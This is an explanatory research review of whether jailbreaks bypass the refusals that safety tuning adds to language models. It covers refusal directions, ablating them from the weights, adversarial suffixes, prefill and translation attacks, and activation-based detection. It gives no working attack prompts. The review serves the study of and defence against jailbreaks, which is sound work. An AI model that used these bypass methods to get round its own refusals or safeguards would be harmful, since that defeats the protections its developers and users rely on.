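# Whether adversarial inputs can bypass the refusals that safety tuning adds to a language model

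## What safety tuning adds to a model and why it might be bypassed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers make one in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, software runs the program on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the program gets better at predicting the next piece. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text that occurs in its training data, including text about poisons and malware.

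The second stage starts from the pretrained weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it as further training for instruction following, human preference and safety. Safety tuning is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It often works on a plainly worded request and fails on a cleverly worded one. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-tuned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

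One explanation for jailbreaks is that safety tuning leaves harmful knowledge in the model and adds an internal signal that triggers refusal. An attacker then needs only an input that fails to set off the signal. If this is right, training a model to refuse more firmly may never be enough, and developers would have to remove the knowledge or keep the model from learning it. Testing this explanation requires examining what happens inside the model between a request and a reply.

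### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things to a token's list. An attention step brings in information from the tokens before it, and a second step, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the list on its own. Both steps add their output to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

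$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The list $x_i^{(l)}$ is the token's activation at that layer. The running total, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so at any depth it equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls this view central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of its parts. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

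An activation is a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. A direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers have found that how far an activation lies along a direction often tracks something meaningful, such as the sentiment of a passage or the language of the text. The further an activation lies along a refusal direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. The refusal region is the part of the space where a prompt's activation leads the model to refuse.

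Two interventions let a researcher check whether a direction matters. Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, then $\hat r^{\top}x$ is how far the activation $x$ reaches along it, and the ablated activation is

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction. If ablation stops the model from refusing and steering makes it refuse harmless requests, then the direction helps cause refusal.

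### The argument in four premises

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, put the argument into a figure caption. Traditional training, in their account, induces refusal states inside the model, but "harmful states remain accessible once these initial refusal states are bypassed". They offered this as the motivation for circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the harmful states themselves. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

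1. The harmful capability survives safety tuning.
2. Refusal depends on a signal in the activations.
3. That signal can change while the processing of the request stays intact.
4. An ordinary input can bring about that change.

The conclusion that text alone can unlock what safety tuning has blocked depends on all four premises. A researcher can establish the first three in the laboratory without settling the fourth, because the intervention used there may do something that no text can.

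Premise 2 requires only that there be a signal, in any form. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction that turns refusal on and off does not show that a model represents refusal through that direction alone. Undiscovered structures may also help cause refusal. If there are several signals, premise 2 still holds, but premise 4 becomes harder to satisfy because an input might have to lower them all at once.

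A working jailbreak does not prove the argument either. The attacker's wording may have changed how the model processes the whole request, making the reply evasive, garbled or off-topic, and premise 3 excludes such cases.

### An invented example with two numbers

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, a content value and a refusal value. The content value measures how fully the model has worked out what the request asks for. The model refuses whenever the refusal value exceeds 2. All the figures here are invented.

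A harmful request produces the activation (3, 4), where the first number is the content value and the second is the refusal value. The refusal value is above the threshold, so the model refuses. The attacker then finds a wording that produces (3, 1). The content value is unchanged, but the refusal value is now below the threshold, so the model gives a full answer. Ablating the refusal direction would have the same effect, since it turns (3, 4) into (3, 0).

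Now suppose that training had tied the two values together, so that the refusal value always equals the content value plus one. The original request still produces (3, 4), and the model still refuses. But an attacker who lowers the refusal value to 1 also lowers the content value to 0, so the model no longer refuses but lacks the content it needs to answer. Even an attack that lowers the refusal value only to the threshold reduces the content value from 3 to 1. Premise 3 holds in the first model and fails in the second, but an outside observer could not tell them apart by their responses to the unmodified request.

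*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows small networks in which two features, A and B, occupy opposite ends of one axis, and an edit that removes the axis removes both. It also shows that a later nonlinear step can suppress the output for B while the output for A survives, so sharing an axis does not by itself guarantee that both outputs survive or disappear together.

In large models, the evidence comes mostly from the quality of jailbroken answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that got past safety tuning tended to make the model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which gave this loss its name, measured it by training models to refuse harmless questions in subjects with checkable answers, such as biology and mathematics, and then jailbreaking them.

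Jailbreaks reduce performance less in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less performance, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Performance still tended to drop on tasks that rely on reasoning. The study used one model family and harmless questions, and it measured the performance loss separately from whether an attack got past the safeguards.

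These results favour premise 3 for strong models, but only indirectly, because they concern the model's answers and not its internal workings. A worse answer need not mean that refusal and content share anything inside the model. For example, a jailbreak that puts the request in a cipher or a rare language makes it harder to read, and that alone may make a weaker model answer worse.

### Suppression and removal

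Premise 1 is, in effect, that safety tuning suppresses a capability without removing it. The capability stays in the weights and only its use is blocked, so an adversarial input might unblock it.

A model's failure to give an answer does not show whether training removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", proposes a stricter test for removal, which is to compare the model with one retrained from scratch without the data in question. By that standard, training a model to refuse is not removal, and neither is training it to give certain sentences a low probability, because the model may still hold the same knowledge in paraphrase. Even a model that never saw the data might produce something similar by piecing the answer together from its other training data, so a model may still give the answer after removal.

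Retraining a large model just for comparison is expensive. Removal is also hard. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful. The survey adds that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, and it presents suppression as the pragmatic alternative.

Researchers often attack a model to test whether training has removed unwanted knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible outcomes by strength. At the lowest level, the model no longer produces the unwanted material under standard prompting, which protects against an outsider who asks in the normal way. At a higher level, training has weakened the knowledge inside the model without wholly erasing it. The highest level is true forgetting, which would hold against every attacker,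 including one with full access to the model's internals, and which the survey calls an open challenge. How strongly a failed attack supports a claim of removal therefore depends on how much access the attacker had to the model.

### Three kinds of access

An attacker with text access can write to the model and read its replies, as any chatbot user can. An attacker with activation access can change the numbers in the residual stream while the model is running. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them or train the model further, and also has the other two kinds of access because they can run the model on their own machine.

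Some attacks fit more than one of these categories. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues it. Anyone with the weights can do this, and so can an ordinary customer if the service allows it. An adversarial suffix is plain text that anybody could paste after a request, but the automated search that finds it may need the weights.

How vulnerable a model looks depends heavily on how much access the attacker has. Zou and colleagues ran a range of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with ordinary refusal training. The model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when they asked plainly. The rate rose to 18.7% when a second language model reworded the requests, 44.5% when they added suffixes found by an automated search, and 91.2% when they attacked the model's internal representations directly.

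That last figure does not show what a prompt could achieve. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce the activations that steering produces. A model accepts only a countable number of prompts, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of those points almost surely lands between them. The paper also reports a difference in practice, using a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its own activations. A simple attack that fixed the first word of the reply succeeded on 0% of harmful requests, while steering succeeded on 91%.

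This does not refute premise 4, because an attacker doesn't need to copy the steered state. The premise requires only some text that lowers the refusal signal far enough and preserves the content. In the invented example, perhaps no wording produces exactly (3, 1), but another produces (2.9, 1.3) and the model still answers. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but one of their experiments shows that a prompt can get past refusal without moving the model closer to the steered state. Prompts with 32 or 64 worked examples of compliance got past refusal in a small Llama model even as its activations moved further from the steered ones.

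There is direct but small-scale evidence that text can lower the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that a 1.8-billion-parameter model refused and appended the same adversarial suffix to each. The signal fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one model.

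A successful attack does not necessarily show that the premises are true. A text jailbreak does not show which internal change let it through, so it cannot confirm premise 2 or 3 unless someone also examines the activations. An attack that changes the weights by training the model further on harmful material may teach it something new, so a harmful answer afterwards does not prove that the capability survived safety tuning.

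### Measuring attack success

Nearly all the evidence on jailbreaks comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Somebody or something has to decide what counts as one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of the rate as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t\le K_i : J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big].$$

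Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for success. $K_i$ is the number of attempts on that request, up to a limit $K$. A request counts as broken if $J$ returns 1 for any of its replies. The rate therefore depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as the attack.

The simplest automated judge, string matching, searches a reply for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. A reply can pass this test and still be useless. Souly and colleagues had people score 1,361 replies to jailbreak attempts and compared their scores with those of automated judges. String matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreak methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so it tended to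 rank methods higher when people found them less effective.

Translation attacks show how this happens. Nguyen and colleagues gave three small models harmful requests in languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. String matching counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 91% figure for steering in the previous section also relies on string matching, so it shows that refusals stopped but is weak evidence of how harmful the answers were.

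The stricter judge followed a rubric that Souly and colleagues devised, in which a language model grades each reply by the formula

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Refusals and compliant replies with no content both score zero. This kind of measure is more useful for the four premises because it distinguishes a model that refuses to answer from one that is unable to.

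Model judges make mistakes, and their error rate depends on what they judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on the same human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset, while the HarmBench classifier agreed on 88.3%. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human-checked labels, the same classifier was right about 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain requests and 58% on another's, and judges in general performed close to chance.

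Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies. Mu's first dataset includes outright refusals, which are easy to recognise. Another automated judge had already flagged every reply in *A Coin Flip for Safety* as harmful, rightly or wrongly, before any person saw it, which removed the easy cases. Near-chance accuracy therefore understates how well a judge does on an average reply. It is a reasonable guide to attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep whichever one the judge rates highest, because that selection favours replies the judge gets wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

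The number of attempts affects the measured success rate even with a perfect judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Even if the difference were large and statistically significant, a doctor couldn't use it to judge which treatment is better.

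Repeating a harmful request can bypass refusals even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each with the wording unchanged. String matching found at least one success for every request, the rubric judge for half of them, and an informal reading by hand for about 42%. The researchers hypothesise that safety tuning may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. Their hypothesis is about behaviour, since counting replies cannot show what safety tuning did to the weights.

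## An experiment on what safety tuning changes inside a model

To see how safety tuning changes a model's weights, researchers need copies from just before and just after the tuning, but developers often release only the finished model. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, therefore trained small models on an artificial language and kept both copies. They subtracted one set of weights from the other and examined how the difference acted on safe requests, unsafe requests and jailbreaks.

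### A language in which harm depends on the combination

A request usually contains a task and an object, and neither alone determines whether the request is harmful. Designing a cycle and giving the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Refusing every request that contains "design" or "bomb" would reject harmless requests too, so a model has to consider the two words together.

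The artificial language has the same property. An object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols that a grammar generates by expanding a starting symbol through several rounds of rules. A task is a symbol that stands for a fixed substitution, which swaps each symbol in the string for another. Every request contains two task symbols and an object, and the correct answer is the object with both substitutions applied. If the request is unsafe, the model must instead repeat a single "null" symbol, which represents a refusal.

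Whether a request is unsafe depends on its task and on which of two kinds of grammar branch produced its object. Of the ten tasks used in safety tuning, two are safe with objects from either kind, two are unsafe with both, and six are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other. A model that used only the task or only the object would often misjudge whether a request is safe.

The models had six layers and about three million weights, over two thousand times fewer than the smallest Llama 2. They first learned the grammar and the substitutions, and then went through one of three kinds of safety tuning. In supervised tuning, the model sees each request with the preferred answer $y^p$ and learns to make that answer more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a rejected answer $y^r$, and trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than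 it did before tuning. The third method was a form of unlearning, which developers more often use to take knowledge out of a model. If $\ell(y)$ is the penalty for giving an answer $y$ a low probability, then supervised tuning minimises $\ell(y^p)$, while this form of unlearning minimises

$$\ell(y^p)-\gamma\,\ell(y^r),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The second term rewards the model for making the rejected answer improbable. For an unsafe request, the rejected answer is the one that carries out the task.

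Jain and colleagues ran each method at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. All six resulting models scored at least 98.6% on safe requests and at least 99.6% on unsafe ones, where the correct response was the null answer. It was almost impossible to tell from their behaviour on plain requests how differently they would respond to attacks.

### Two clusters and a change in the weights

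Inside the tuned models, safe and unsafe requests produced two separate clusters of activations. To measure this, Jain and colleagues took activations from the MLP step of each layer and computed the mean for safe requests, $\mu^S$, and for unsafe requests, $\mu^U$. For a request $x$ with activation $a(x)$, they then calculated

$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu^U\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu^S\rVert,$$

which is the distance to the unsafe mean minus the distance to the safe mean. A positive $\tau$ means that the activation is nearer the safe mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe mean is at (0, 0) and the unsafe mean at (10, 0). An activation at (1, 0) is 9 from the unsafe mean and 1 from the safe mean, so $\tau=8$. An activation at (9, 0) gives $\tau=-8$.

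Average $\tau$ was positive for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers. The gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised tuning, and wider at the higher learning rate. A standard clustering algorithm with no access to the labels also sorted most later-layer activations correctly into safe and unsafe groups.

The clusters come from a change in the weights. An MLP step begins by multiplying the incoming activation $a$ by a matrix of weights. If $W$ is that matrix before safety tuning and $\Delta W$ is what the tuning added, the tuned model computes

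$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa+\Delta W\,a.$$

For safe requests, $\Delta W\,a$ was close to zero, so the tuned model processed them almost exactly as before. For unsafe requests, it was much larger and moved them mostly in directions that $W$ could not produce. Because the sum still includes the old product $Wa$, safety tuning at this step leaves the existing computation in place and adds a term that responds to unsafe requests. This is close to the assumption behind the argument about jailbreaks.

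An intervention by Jain and colleagues supports the view that $\Delta W$ causes refusal. They replaced the matrix with $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$ from 0 (the untuned model) through 1 (the tuned model) to 1.5. The clusters moved further apart as $\alpha$ rose. In the models with supervised tuning, raising $\alpha$ above 1 made jailbreaks less successful, with little loss of performance on safe requests. The other two methods showed no such benefit.

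Safety tuning also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. The researchers measured how activations vary around the cluster's mean and split that variation among perpendicular directions. In a model tuned with DPO, one direction came to account for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's total spread (its nuclear norm, the sum of the spreads along all the directions), so the cluster is long and thin. The safe cluster is closer to round, with 12% of its spread along its most spread-out direction.

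The 62% measures how unsafe activations differ from one another, not how much the refusal depends on that long axis, so it doesn't establish that the axis is a refusal direction. The tuning may also encourage the shape, since every unsafe request has the same one-symbol answer and the model has little need to distinguish among them. Jain and colleagues chose a single symbol because real refusals are repetitive, but real refusals vary more than that.

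The tuned models also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. Jain and colleagues measured sensitivity by how fast the model's strongest output changes as the input changes. Sensitivity to changes in unsafe requests fell more with DPO and unlearning, so small adjustments to a refused request should be less likely to bypass those models' refusals.

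### How the jailbreaks got through

The researchers built three kinds of jailbreak from the language's symbols. A mixed-task attack combines a safe task with an unsafe one. A mixed-object attack uses a string that draws on both the safe and the unsafe branches of the grammar. An unfamiliar-symbol attack uses a task symbol that did not appear in safety tuning but specifies the same substitution as one that did. This third attack imitates a request in a natural language that safety tuning did not cover.

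The success rates, in per cent, show how often the models carried out the task when they should have refused:

| Tuning method | Learning rate | Mixed task | Mixed object | Unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | lower | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised | higher | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | lower | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| DPO | higher | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | lower | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
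| Unlearning | higher | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

Jain and colleagues concentrate on the DPO model trained at the higher learning rate. The strongest attack on it succeeded 97.2% of the time and the weakest 31.5%. In the activations from successful attacks, the average $\tau$ was closer to that of safe requests for stronger types of attack. $\Delta W$ reacted strongly to plain unsafe requests but had almost the same small effect on mixed-object attacks as on safe requests, so these attacks barely activated the mechanism that tuning had added to the weights.

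They found a similar pattern with embedding attacks, which append between one and ten optimised vectors to the request. With more vectors, the attack became stronger and the activations moved gradually towards the safe cluster. Measured by the models' sensitivity to small changes, however, jailbreaks became more like safe requests but remained partly distinct from them.

### Weighing the inference

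Part of the result follows from looking only at successful attacks. If $\Delta W$ produces refusals, the attacks that avoid refusal will tend to be those that barely engage it. The finding is still informative, because a model could have engaged $\Delta W$ fully and answered anyway, and these models did not. But it doesn't show how well closeness to the safe cluster predicts an attack's success, which would be better tested by comparing failed and successful attacks of the same type.

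Two of the attacks also include some safe content, a safe task in mixed-task requests and safe material in mixed-object strings, so their inputs would move somewhat towards the safe cluster even if the attacks failed. The unfamiliar-symbol attack is a cleaner test because it means the same as a request the model has learned to refuse.

The jailbreak success rates may overstate how often the request alone would get an answer. One supervised model scored 100% at giving the null answer to unsafe requests and 72.8% at carrying them out, but a single freely written reply could not do both. The test probably supplies the correct earlier symbols of whichever answer it is scoring and checks only the next symbol, which would make it resemble a prefill attack. The jailbreak rates are overstated if they come from the same procedure.

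Jain and colleagues report that attacks are harder against DPO and unlearning than against supervised tuning. The table supports this, but almost all of the improvement is in the mixed-task attack, whose success rate falls from 92.5% to 27.1% across the six models. The other two attacks never drop below 92%, and raising the learning rate with DPO and unlearning made them slightly more successful. Stronger training on the same examples therefore helped mainly against one attack. The experiment doesn't test tuning data that includes mixed objects or the missing symbols, so it is weak evidence that refusal training must fail.

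The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a developer could remove a harmful capability. Here the capability is applying a substitution, and for six of the ten tasks the model needs the same substitution to answer safe requests, so training could hardly erase it without damaging useful behaviour. Dangerous knowledge in a real model may be easier to separate from useful knowledge, for instance if it consists of facts that are rarely needed to answer harmless requests.

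### The checks on Llama

In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues say that the controlled setting is a way to generate plausible hypotheses, and that they verified some of their claims on Llama models. They wrote about 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, each pairing a task with an object, and used GPT-4 to expand each set to 500. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The chat models formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe prompts. The base version of Llama-2 did not, but the separation grew as they moved its weights step by step towards those of the chat version.

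The researchers also subtracted the base weights of Llama-2 from the chat weights. As in the artificial models, the difference mostly produced outputs in directions that the base weights did not. But Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning and no safety tuning, so they used the base model instead. The difference therefore includes changes from both instruction tuning and safety tuning.

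The Llama checks support the claim that tuning creates two clusters, and they give some support to the account of the weights. They did not include jailbreaks, so the paper's evidence that jailbreaks succeed by resembling safe requests comes entirely from its work with the artificial language.

### Where jailbreaks lie in real models

Evidence from real models is mixed. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, and then applied them to jailbreaks. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten layers of Llama-2-7B, the probes still classified jailbreaks that disguised the request as code or a layered story as safe, but they classified some other kinds as harmful.

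This fits the resemblance account for many jailbreaks, at least in early layers. But a probe with two labels can only classify each activation as safe or harmful, even if it resembles neither. He and colleagues also warn that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the distinction when it refuses.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that small samples had made jailbreaks look more like harmless prompts than they are. An earlier analysis by He's group used 100 prompts of each type and placed most jailbreaks with the harmless prompts. When Gao and Geng's team repeated it with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, about half the jailbreaks fell with the harmful ones. In another comparison, jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts with 60 samples per type, but separate from both harmless and harmful prompts with 500.

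Those comparisons use two-dimensional maps of activations that have thousands of dimensions. The mapping method chooses its axes from the data, so adding prompts can shift the existing points as well as add new ones. Groups that overlap on the map may be separate in the full space.

Gao and colleagues provide firmer evidence by measuring distances between activations. They ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chat model: 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones, and jailbreaks from seven methods. At a given layer, they found the ball in activation space that contained 80% of the harmful prompts. Under 40% of jailbreak activations fell inside it. They conclude that the model's refusals cover a closed region of activation space and that jailbreaks move activations outside it. This shift was largest in the early and middle layers.

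On this account, an attacker doesn't have to imitate a harmless request, because moving the activations out of the region in any direction is enough. To test this, Gao and colleagues pushed harmful activations in random directions. With no push, the model refused over 99% of the time. Refusals fell as the push grew, and at the first layer they fell sharply between distances of 10 and 20. However, the researchers counted refusals by string matching, which would count a garbled reply as a successful bypass. In one of their examples, the model complied after a push of 30 but refused again after a push of 80, which does not suggest that the region has a sharp boundary.

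Their defence also tests whether being inside the ball is enough to cause refusal. It pulls extreme activation values back towards the average, which brought every jailbreak activation inside the ball. Vicuna-7B's refusal rate rose from 4% to 100% against one suffix attack, but only from 6% to 44% against AutoDAN, an automated method that produces readable jailbreaks. The ball is therefore at best a rough outline of the refusal region. Vicuna is also a poor model in which to look for such a region, because its developers gave it no dedicated safety training.

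Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found prompts that were far from both groups, using a different measure on Llama-3-8B. JBShield is a defence that detects jailbreaks from activations, and their paper re-examines it. They described each prompt by 15 numbers, which record how closely its activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. They then measured the distance from this list of numbers, $f$, to a group of prompts with mean $\mu$ as

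$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the group's members vary, so $d$ measures distance in units of the group's spread. Each prompt's score was the smaller of its distances to the harmless and harmful groups.

Ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts both had a median score of 2.7, while 164 prompts with adversarial suffixes had a median of 7.1. At the earliest of the three layers, the suffix prompts lay between the two ordinary groups in their alignment with the refusal direction, and by the last layer they had moved towards the harmful group. A prompt "outside both groups" can therefore lie in the gap between them, since a point midway between two tight clusters is far from both relative to their spread.

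The search that produced these suffixes directly targeted alignment with the refusal direction, which the 15 numbers also measure. Other jailbreaks may look less unusual. Derya and Sunar set a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary prompts and tested it on 50 prompts from each of nine other attacks. It caught all the requests written in Zulu or in an encoded text format, 88% of those with standard adversarial suffixes, and 72% of the AutoDAN prompts. It caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. Derya and Sunar attribute the low figure to PAIR prompts lying close to harmless ones.

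The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because $\tau$ depends on the difference between two distances and not on how large they are. Take the invented means again, with the safe mean at (0, 0) and the unsafe mean at (10, 0). An activation at (−40, 30) is 50 from the safe mean and about 58.3 from the unsafe one, so $\tau$ is about 8.3. That is slightly higher than the value of 8 at (1, 0), which is only 1 from the safe mean. A jailbreak could therefore score as safe on Jain and colleagues' measure and still lie far outside both clusters. The small response of $\Delta W$ is consistent with an activation near the safe cluster or far from both, since it shows only that the activation lies mostly outside the directions to which $\Delta W$ responds.

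A model's activations also depend on the type of jailbreak. *TERM* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, maps the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Some families of jailbreak form their own clusters on these maps, while others overlap with harmless prompts. The paper treats the maps as qualitative illustrations.

A jailbreak's position can also change as it passes through the layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks look harmless at layer 5 and harmful by layer 15. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) measures how close each prompt is to the harmless and harmful groups at every layer, and finds that jailbreaks move back and forth between the two. Researchers who examine different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prompt.

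### What this means for detection

A detector that looks for activations like those of known harmful requests will miss a jailbreak whose activations resemble those of a harmless prompt. Training the detector on additional plain harmful requests will not help much, because their activations also differ from the jailbreak's.

The resemblance can't be complete, though, because a model that gives a harmful answer must carry information about the harmful request in its activations at some point. A detector might find it at another layer or token. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that average activations for harmless and jailbreak prompts have broadly similar sizes but differ consistently at particular layers. With the output of susceptible layers skipped, 22 of 100 jailbreaks still produced harmful replies. Some of the other 78 replies were merely disrupted, so the result does not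 show that the model recovered its ability to refuse.

If jailbreaks lie outside both groups, a detector can flag any prompt that looks unlike ordinary prompts of either kind. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, which makes it useful against new attacks. But it can also flag harmless prompts that are unusual. The detector that caught every request in Zulu learned what harmless prompts look like from a standard set of instructions, so it might well flag a harmless question in Zulu.

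Even a modest false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 50 false alarms for each real attack. When Derya and Sunar tightened their detector's threshold to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 133 of the 164 suffix prompts, down from all 164.

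## The refusal direction found in thirteen chat models

If a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests form two clusters, the vector from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one is an obvious candidate for a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested such vectors in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that disabled refusal when removed and caused it when added. Most later studies of refusal inside models start from this result.

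### Computing the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded activations at the template tokens, which the chat software inserts after the user's message and which the model reads last before it answers. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the candidate direction is

$$r_i^{(l)}=\mu_i^{(l)}-\nu_i^{(l)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the mean on the harmless ones.

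Subtracting the means cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the grammar of an instruction. It keeps whatever differs consistently between them, which may include more than refusal. The invented model's activations have a content value and a refusal value. If harmful prompts average (3, 4) and harmless ones (1, 0), the difference is (2, 4), which points partly along the content axis. Ablating that direction from (3, 4) leaves (0.8, −0.4), so the model would lose most of the content along with the refusal.

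Arditi and colleagues therefore tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind, looking for a direction that stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour. They describe the result as an existence proof, partly because of this selection step. A model has at least one direction with these properties, but an arbitrary difference of means may not have them.

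The researchers applied the ablation formula given earlier at every layer and token, since a later layer could otherwise write the component back into the residual stream. To steer the model, they added the full difference vector, $x'=x+r$, only at the layer $r$ came from, because a vector added at one layer can carry forward to later ones.

### Removing refusal and causing it

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and an automated classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. Steering with the direction increased refusals of 100 harmless requests. For example, one steered Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

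Anyone with the weights can build the ablation into them permanently, with mathematically identical results. Arditi and colleagues used this version in a larger comparison on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The last column is for adversarial suffixes that a search optimised separately for each request.

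| Model | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without | Suffixes, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | not tested |

With their default system prompt, the Llama-2 models mostly withheld harmful answers even after the refusal direction was removed. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap between the Llama-2 and Qwen models.

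The Llama-2 rows also show that adversarial suffixes can bypass refusals more often than ablation does, with eight times the success rate on the 70B model. Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, so many of those suffixes either pushed it below zero or changed something else that affects refusal.

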